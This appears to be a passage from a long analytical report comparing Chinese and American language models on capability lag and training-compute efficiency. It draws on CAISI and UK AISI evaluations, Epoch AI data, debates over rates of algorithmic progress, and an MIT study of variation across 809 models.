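V4-Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4-Pro has an even chance. CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek had estimated its own lag at three to six months, and CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published scores implied a lag of only two months.

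The lag comes almost entirely from three benchmarks. V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points in cybersecurity, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but by no more than seven on any other test. The mathematics benchmarks do little to distinguish the models because all of them scored 90 or more.

V4-Pro also scored close to GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model released a month earlier. The 51-point difference between them is about as large as its uncertainty. V4-Pro cost less to use on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared prices, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4 mini's training compute.

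### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July, CAISI found a shorter lag. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. However, the tests listed in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) no longer include abstract reasoning, one of V4-Pro's weakest fields, so the two lags aren't fully comparable.

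CAISI has published only a cybersecurity test of Kimi K3, which it ran with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) before Moonshot released the weights. NIST's list of CAISI's work shows no broader assessment. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average.

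Moonshot, K3's developer, reported no cybersecurity benchmarks, so these results don't contradict its own. They show that a model can rank third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and still be far from the frontier in a field the index largely leaves out.

### Did the developers tune their models to the benchmarks?

A developer can raise a public benchmark score without making the model generally better. The questions may leak into the training text, or the developer may train the model on many similar tasks. Private questions prevent leaks, so if a model does well on public tests but badly on private ones, its public scores may overstate its ability.

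CAISI's software results seem to fit this pattern. V4-Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 behind on the private PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for programming, but it scored 42 on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60.

GPT-5.4 mini's results weaken the charge that DeepSeek tuned V4-Pro to the public test. OpenAI's small model scored 73 on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, almost the same as V4-Pro. Either OpenAI tuned it to the public test as much as DeepSeek tuned V4-Pro, or PortBench separates strong models from weaker ones more sharply. The second explanation seems more likely, since the four models' scores are within eight points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but span 37 points on PortBench.

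K3's results on private questions are mixed. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, whose problems Epoch AI mostly keeps private, K3 solved about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested K3 on AA-Briefcase, a set of office tasks that require spreadsheets, presentations and designs. K3 scored 1543, just behind Claude Fable 5's 1574 and 727 points above Kimi K2.6. Leaked answers cannot explain that result because the tasks are fully private.

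K3 therefore seems to be strong at the kinds of work Moonshot trained it for, and much weaker elsewhere. The composite scales weight those kinds of work differently, so the efficiency margin depends on which scale is used. scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 trailed the American frontier by about a month and a half on that index, compared with about five months on the ECI.

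K3 scored higher than K2.6 while producing fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 132 million for K3 over the whole index and 166 million for K2.6. But each K3 token takes 3.2 times as much arithmetic, so K3 still used about 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

### Objections to the tests

CAISI isn't a disinterested tester, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also administers the limits on chip exports to China. It did commit to its benchmarks before seeing V4-Pro's results, but its weighting affected the outcome. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, although cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. V4-Pro did badly on both of those benchmarks, which together made up two fifths of the total weight. CAISI also ran only some of the cybersecurity tasks on V4-Pro and estimated the full score from those.

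PortBench is private, which keeps developers from training on it but also prevents outsiders from checking whether its tasks are fair. CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of the benchmark when it reported V4-Pro's score.

Scores can also depend on the test software, token budget and prompt. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program with a fixed token budget, which may lower the scores of models that were trained with different software or that write long answers. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' for reasons like these. It measured 56.2 for K2 Thinking, below the 65.8 that Moonshot had reported for the original K2, but it also measured only 63.0 for GPT-5. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

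In the cybersecurity tests, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is reasonable for comparing capability, but the public versions would have done worse.

A different problem is that tests through third-party services can make Chinese models look less efficient than they are. Companies such as Fireworks and Together run open models on their own servers and sell access. A host may store the weights in fewer bits, limit the length of answers or handle software tools incorrectly, any of which can lower a score. Epoch AI's data list runs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, and of K2 Thinking through Together, alongside runs through the developers' own services.

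CAISI downloaded the weights of the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own rented servers instead of using hosted services. It checked the set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. Because CAISI ran the models itself, its results cannot reflect the secret relaying to Claude that Anthropic alleged.

### Equal scores on similar compute

The ECI allows a broader comparison. These are Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025, with V3.2's compute taken from a later version of the data:

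| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 | 136.9–141.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 141.6 | 139.0–143.7 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | unknown | 144.9 | 142.5–147.0 |
| Qwen3 flagship | April 2025 | 4.8 | 139.4 | 134.2–141.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 141.8 | 139.0–143.8 |
| Qwen3 flagship, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
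| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 | 135.2–143.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

Models from three Chinese companies scored about 145 with between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's result with R1 was a fluke or depended on one company's hidden compute. The three models matched o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and scored about five points above gpt-oss-120b, which used about as much compute.

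Alibaba's July update raised the Qwen3 flagship by six points with no change in its compute figure, and the two ranges don't overlap.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored nearly the same as the updated R1. Its compute estimate is more reliable than o1's, though Epoch AI still gives it only the middle of three confidence grades. R1 used 8.3 times less compute and came out three months later. After adjusting for efficiency gains over those months, its margin is 6.2 if efficiency improves 3× a year and 4.6 if it improves 10×. R1 therefore still has a large margin when capability is measured independently.

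### How long is the lag?

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months at different times. From January 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight ECI points, according to Epoch AI. Other testers give a range of results:

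| Source and measure | Model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, four fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the cybersecurity lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. scaling01's figures for K3 compare it with the nearest American models, but trend lines through each country's best models give longer lags of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

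The lag may have started to grow since then. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and pointed to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

All these lags are measured between release dates, and scaling01 thinks they understate the American lead. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release.

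### What the lag implies about efficiency

A lag can be converted into a catch-up rate, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level that others have already reached. If a follower matches the leader's model L months later with 1/g of the compute, then:

catch-up rate = g^(12/L)

| Lag | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8× | 27× | 1,000× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 6.6× | 52× |
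| 8 months | 2.8× | 5.2× | 32× |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 2.6× | 7.2× |

At the average lag of seven months, a Chinese model beats a trend of 3× a year if the American model it matched used more than 1.9 times as much compute, and a trend of 10× a year if that model used more than 3.8 times as much. The formula treats the whole difference in compute as progress made during the lag, even if the follower was already more efficient when the lag began, so the very high rates in the top row don't mean that methods improve a thousandfold each year.

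The answer therefore depends on g, and American developers seldom publish the figures needed to calculate it. Epoch AI estimated the gap in training compute from data up to January 2025. Among the ten largest models at each point in time, it found that training compute had grown 2.9× a year in China since late 2021, and 4.8× a year elsewhere. At its own growth rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level the rest of the world had already reached, which implies a gap of about 2.9², or 8.4×.

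This ratio is too large to use as g because it compares models from the same date. Chinese models match American ones from seven months earlier, when leading American training runs, which grow 4.8× a year, were 2.5 times smaller. Dividing the ratio by 2.5 gives a g of about 3.4 and a catch-up rate of 8× a year. Epoch AI's alternative fit, which has faster Chinese growth, gives about 5× a year. By either estimate, Chinese developers beat a 3× trend but not a 10× one.

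The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to infer the compute of 11 models from their benchmark scores, and the data are nearly two years old. If the two growth rates had continued, the gap would have widened by a factor of 1.7 each year. Chinese developers still have less hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Capacity limits how much a company can train, but it can't be used to work out how much compute went into a given model.

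Individual models give higher rates. CAISI placed V4-Pro level with GPT-5. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.8 times V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴. With an eight-month lag, the catch-up rate is 18× a year. If efficiency improved at 3× a year, matching GPT-5 after eight months would take 3.3 times the compute V4-Pro used, and at 10× a year it would take 1.5 times as much. Even on CAISI's less flattering assessment, V4-Pro beats the 3× trend if GPT-5 took more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

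The choice of American rival could still reverse this result. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI, below GPT-5's 150, with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the Chinese models' efficiency margin over it would be very large. But small American models also match the Chinese flagships. For the three models that scored about 145 to have beaten a 3× trend relative to o4-mini, OpenAI must have used more than 6.5 × 10²⁴ to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it. If o4-mini took less, and its name suggests a small model, then after allowing for that trend the Chinese developers were no more efficient than OpenAI was with its own small models.

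## Did analysts change their efficiency assumptions after January 2025?

Since January 2025, some analysts have raised the rate at which they expect training methods to improve from 3× a year towards 20×, while others have stayed near 3× or argued for less. Every efficiency margin depends on this rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, matched GPT-5 with much less compute than expected at 3× a year, but slightly more than expected at 20×.

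### The starting point

The usual estimate that efficiency improves 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author, Anson Ho, works at Epoch AI. Ho's team fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The estimate was always very uncertain, and Epoch AI puts its 95% range at 1.5× to 64× after an update to the data. It also covers only pre-training, and the data end before the first reasoning models.

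Ho's statistical model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated the rate of efficiency growth, objected that some developers are clearly ahead of others and that correcting for this might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Ho later called the objection potentially devastating.

A week after R1's release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had done nothing unusual. His team had estimated in 2020 that efficiency improved by 1.68× a year, and he guessed that the rate was now about 4×. At that rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have become three to four times cheaper to train by January 2025. Amodei considered DeepSeek-V3 weaker than those models, which he thought should halve its cost again, so V3 would be on trend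 if it cost about one-eighth as much as they did. He put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars and concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

Amodei's arithmetic is correct. Eight times V3's reported $5.6 million is $45 million, and if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper. But his conclusion depends more on which model V3 is compared with than on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Against Llama 3.1 405B, V3's margin over the trend is 6.9× if efficiency improves 3× a year and 6.1× at Amodei's rate of 4×. He also compared costs in dollars, which include savings from using chips better as well as savings in FLOP. Amodei had reasons to play down the result, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter chip export controls. He did not publish the Sonnet figures that outsiders would need to check his comparison.

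### An estimate from benchmark scores

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues made a new estimate using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises as compute grows. To estimate it, they needed models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. They found three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of:

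e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because it rests on only 12 models from one company. A low k means that extra compute helps little, so better methods must account for more of the progress. Llama 3.1 has a much lower k than the two older families, and the team could not explain why. Other choices change the result too:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Main method, all three Llama families | 6× |
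| Llama 2 only | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 only | 20× |
| Distilled models included, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as a fourth family | 5× |
| k fitted to all models with known compute | 2.7× to 3.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× |
| Direct observation of models with equal capability | 10× (median) |

The fit to all models probably underestimates the rate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes gains from the methods to compute. This correlation also makes it hard to separate the two effects with the single regression.

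Direct observation means finding models with similar capability and measuring how much less compute the later ones used. It avoids the formula but produced rates between 2× and 400× in different ranges of capability. It can also give implausible rates over short periods. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, was about as capable, and used about five times less compute, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if that monthly rate continued for a year. Ho and colleagues considered direct observation the less reliable method and put it in an appendix.

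### Scher's lines on a graph

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, thought direct observation deserved more trust. He published his own estimate on 24 December 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher measured the catch-up rate, which may be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's outputs and know in advance that the goal is possible.

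Scher took each model's compute from Epoch AI's database and its score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He then chose a score, such as 40, and went through the models that had reached it in order of release. He kept a model only if it had used less compute than every earlier one. Finally, he plotted the compute of the remaining models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute for that score. These are seven of the 13 scores he tried:

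| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period covered | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 10.9× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 16.6× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 25.9× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |

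The median across all scores with a usable line was 16×. An average that gave more weight to the scores Scher trusted most was 57×, but it falls to 25× without the line for a score of 45. That line starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, and Scher acknowledged that methods had not improved tenfold in a week.

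The lines for 35 and 40 start on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Scher used only models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate with some confidence, which excluded OpenAI's older o1. The two lines therefore don't include R1's tenfold saving over o1, which had caused the original surprise. They start with R1 as the compute-heavy model and measure how quickly other developers improved on it. Both end in September 2025, around the release of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

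This method is especially sensitive to errors in the compute data, because each line consists of the models with the least compute on record. A model usually drops out if the database overstates its compute, but if the database understates it, the model becomes a point on the line and pulls the line down. A few such errors, including those for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, produced rates of about 200× a year in Scher's early results. He checked the models with the most influence on the results and corrected several figures by hand.

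Using only the "confident" estimates lowered Scher's average to 47× and the median to 13×. Smaller errors must remain, since even a confident estimate can be wrong by a factor of 3. They probably make the measured rate too high, because the chance that at least one model has a badly understated figure grows as developers release more models.

Scher did not fully believe his measurement. Taking other studies into account, he expected a catch-up rate of 20× over the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. He had assumed 3× before the analysis.

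### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on the index study with Ho, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explained most of Scher's result, since any later model looks efficient beside them. He suggested measuring two rates, one for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

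Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of what was effectively one model. The lines for scores of 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model, gave rates of 16× to 26×. Shah found these reasonable, if slightly high, as a measure of how fast the resources needed to reach a given benchmark score are falling.

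He was more concerned that, even with only the confident estimates, the rates ranged from 1.15× to 19,400× depending on a choice of score that should have mattered little. Scher replied that this was a reason to doubt any exact figure, but that most of the rates were still above 3×.

Shah also thought that benchmark scores exaggerate progress, because later developers train more deliberately for the tests and because test questions leak into training text over time. Scher agreed that these were real limitations. Ho and colleagues had looked for such an effect by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, but a difference of that size could easily have been chance. If the difference was real, it was about as large as the gain from doubling compute at k = 0.168.

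Scher and Shah disagreed most about reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computation while answering. Scher treated reasoning as an improvement in methods like any other, and considered the cost of answering too small to matter for the risks he was studying. Shah objected that the point of measuring training compute was to measure cost, and that reasoning shifts some of that cost from training to answering. He thought the cost of answering does matter for economically valuable tasks.

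By the end, Shah and Scher held similar views. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for the catch-up rate, and Scher said he should have seen that earlier because the figure had only ever covered pre-training.

### Progress that depends on scale

Other researchers doubted that methods had improved even threefold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's 2024 paper had implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the older LSTM design cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7.

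Most of the missing improvement seems to come from changes that save more as compute grows, as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers does. Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× |
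| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

That total is equivalent to about 2.1× a year. Epoch AI quotes 2.23×, apparently from an earlier version of the paper. The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest models in the experiment, which had fewer than 30 million parameters. The LSTM's scaling is especially uncertain, because few people have tried to train that design well at large sizes.

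If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that grow larger over time without any new invention. The series improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of equal compute, but shows no improvement when compared with dense Transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage.

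Scale-dependent gains can't explain why Chinese developers did so well with little compute. The largest gain in the table comes from Transformers, which DeepSeek and Meta both used, so it doesn't explain the difference between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. A method that saves more at larger scales would also have helped Meta more, since Meta used about ten times as much compute.

### Progress from better data

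Training text has improved as well as network design. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objected to crediting algorithms with all the progress that compute growth doesn't explain. Patel and Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took a published model design and a public text collection for each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

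Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold in total, much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two factors would give. The separate savings partly overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment.

Patel and Han gave several reasons why their rate is so far below 3×. Their models were too small to benefit from many design changes, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also left out text written by AI models, which Alibaba and Moonshot used heavily. But better text may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

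### Who revised, and why

Ho changed his mind most clearly. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, he raised his estimate from 3× to a best guess of about 10×, mainly because the new figure includes post-training, which the old one left out. His list of earlier results includes an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a one-off gain of about ten times on science and mathematics tests. He also gave weight to better data and to the higher estimates from late 2025.

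Ho still found a rate of 10× a year hard to reconcile with what he knew of the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a roughly millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet their designs are not that different. His range of 2× to 50× reflects this doubt.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
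| Amodei, January 2025 | a guess, including better use of chips | 4× | not given |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pre-training | 3× | 2×–40× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | network design and training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | mostly pre-training | 6× | 2×–50× |
| Scher, December 2025, measured | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | varies by score |
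| Scher, December 2025, believed | catch-up | 20× | 2×–200× |
| Ho, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2×–50× |
| Patel and Han, September 2026 | small-scale pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49×–1.65× |

Neither Ho nor Scher gave a Chinese release as the reason for revising. Ho wrote that fast progress, along with distillation, helps explain how quickly R1 approached o1. Scher revised because of newer data and the inclusion of post-training. The rise from 3× to 6× in the index study came from a new measure of capability and from Meta's models. When Ho and colleagues added a Chinese model family, Qwen2.5, the rate was slightly lower. The Chinese releases mattered mainly because their developers, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, published enough information for the models to be used as data.

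Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used their own statistical model and kept their estimate at 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts the rate far lower. It attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, to better learning methods, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training text. It argues that Ho's 2024 figure largely reflects growing scale and that Amodei may have counted some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, on top of the growth in compute, would count the same improvement twice.

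As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. It attributes the drop to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), software that makes fuller use of the chips (2.5), and better training text (8). Only the better methods and text reduce the FLOP needed, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7× a year. That rate is close to Patel and Han's result, and it also comes from a very small model.

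Evidence from prices is weaker because it concerns the cost of running models. Scher found that the price per token for a given score had fallen about 82× a year, but newer models write far more tokens. *Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, accounted for the extra tokens and found that the price of a given benchmark result fell 5× to 10× a year. For open models, the fall was about 3× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The sceptical essay accepts that figure and attributes most of it to distillation from larger models into smaller ones.

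### What a higher rate does to the margins

At a higher rate, some Chinese models no longer beat their compute-based estimates:

| Comparison | 3× | 10× | 20× | 57× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 against o1 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B against Qwen2.5-72B | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro against GPT-5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

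R1 and V3 followed their rivals so quickly that they stay ahead at every rate, assuming the compute figure for o1 is roughly right. V4-Pro is ahead only at the lower rates. The test is partly circular at Scher's rates because he measured them on a set of models that included R1 and Qwen3. A rate of 20× or 57× therefore already includes some of the efficiency that the margin is meant to measure.

### The forecasts for September 2026

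Scher and Shah each started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and had an index score of 65.9 in Scher's data. Each predicted the least training compute that any model would have used to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026, a year after V3.2-Exp's release.

| | Best guess (FLOP) | 80% range (FLOP) | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
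| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

Shah had assumed that the index would behave predictably, but Artificial Analysis replaced it within weeks. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0, from January 2026, dropped three well-known tests. The best score fell from 73 to 50 under the new version, according to The Decoder. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2, which added harder office tasks and removed GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it.

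A score of 65 therefore meant something very different by the forecast date. In August 2026, the best model under version 4.1, Claude Fable 5, scored 59.9. Taken literally, the forecasts required a model better than Claude Fable 5, trained with less compute than Qwen3's flagship. Neither could come true, but their failure is not evidence of how fast efficiency improved.

It is fairer to look for a model as capable as V3.2-Exp. Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* lists that model at 32.9, apparently under version 4, which is half its old score. A better yardstick would be the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can add new tests without changing the meaning of its scores. V3.2-Exp scores 144 there, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, and 99 of the 242 models on the list score higher. Most of them have no published token count, however, so only a few candidates remain:

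| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving over V3.2-Exp | Within the 80% range of |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, April 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5× | neither |
| MiniMax-M2, October 2025 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2× | Scher |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, August 2026 | about 4 × 10²³ | about 9× | both |

MiniMax-M2 used the least training compute of the candidates with both a published token count and an independent result. It ranked first among open-weight models on the index a month after V3.2-Exp came out, so it was presumably at least as capable as V3.2-Exp. It may still have scored below 65, because the score of 65.9 might belong to the final V3.2, a stronger model released before Scher last updated his data. If M2 did score below 65, V4-Flash would be the better-documented candidate that used the least compute, and both forecasters would have been too optimistic.

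Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comes much closer to their best guesses, but the evidence for it is weaker. Alibaba reported only that it used a ninth of the FLOP of the Qwen3.5 flagship and roughly matched it before post-training. The figure of 4 × 10²³ FLOP assumes that the flagship was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, and no independent score compares Flash-Next with V3.2-Exp. If the token count is right and Flash-Next matches V3.2-Exp, the compute needed to reach that level fell about ninefold in eleven months, which is close to Ho's 10× a year and somewhat slower than Scher and Shah expected. Ninefold would be a minimum, because another developer may have reached the same level with less compute and not published its token count.

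## How wrong can an observer be who knows only the training compute?

Suppose a government knows how much compute a foreign developer used to train a new model but can't test it. To judge the model's capability, the government needs to know how much capability varies among models trained with the same compute. Comparisons of individual releases can't show this because analysts pick pairs of models that are close in ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this variation across 809 language models.

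### What 809 models show

The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025, so they include DeepSeek-V3 but none of the later releases followed here. The three researchers, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated each model's compute with the 6ND rule and took its score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses. They then converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 70% has 0.85. Finally, they fitted this formula:

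log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute thus adds 0.79, which raises a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect covers progress that all developers share. The developer effect covers what one company does better than others, including its data and any teacher models. The remainder is specific to each model.

An effect of e is equivalent to multiplying the compute by 10^(e ÷ 0.79). DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 therefore makes it 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft's effect of 1.41 makes it 60.5 times as efficient.

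Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The developer explains 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% to differences between individual models.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. They took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and split each one's log-odds into the parts that came from compute, date, developer and model. Compute's part was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which on its own should have raised its log-odds by 2.9, and it scored 2.5 higher. Compute therefore explains why the best model of 2025 was so much better than the best of 2023, but it is much less help to an observer comparing two models whose compute differs by a factor of three.

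The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also doubtful. The estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models, and is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4. If the true figure were a tenth of that, compute would have added 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain. The researchers repeated their analysis without the website's figures and again found that compute mattered most at the frontier.

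### From a 41-fold spread to an error band

Even models from the same developer and period differ widely. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would get out of 41 times as much. In log-odds, that spread is:

0.79 × log₁₀(41) ≈ 1.27

If the spread is centered on the prediction, a predicted score of 70% (0.85 in log-odds) has a range of ±0.64 in log-odds, or roughly 55% to 82%, and eight models in ten should fall inside it. In terms of compute, the error is a factor of 6.4 (the square root of 41) in either direction. An observer who knows only that a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP should expect it to perform like a typical model trained with anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

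This band is for an observer who also knows the developer and the release date. With compute alone, the unexplained share of the variation rises from 47% to about 68%, which widens the band by a factor of about 1.2. The band around a predicted 70% then becomes 52–83%, and the 41-fold spread becomes about 85-fold. This correction is rough because compute, date and developer are correlated.

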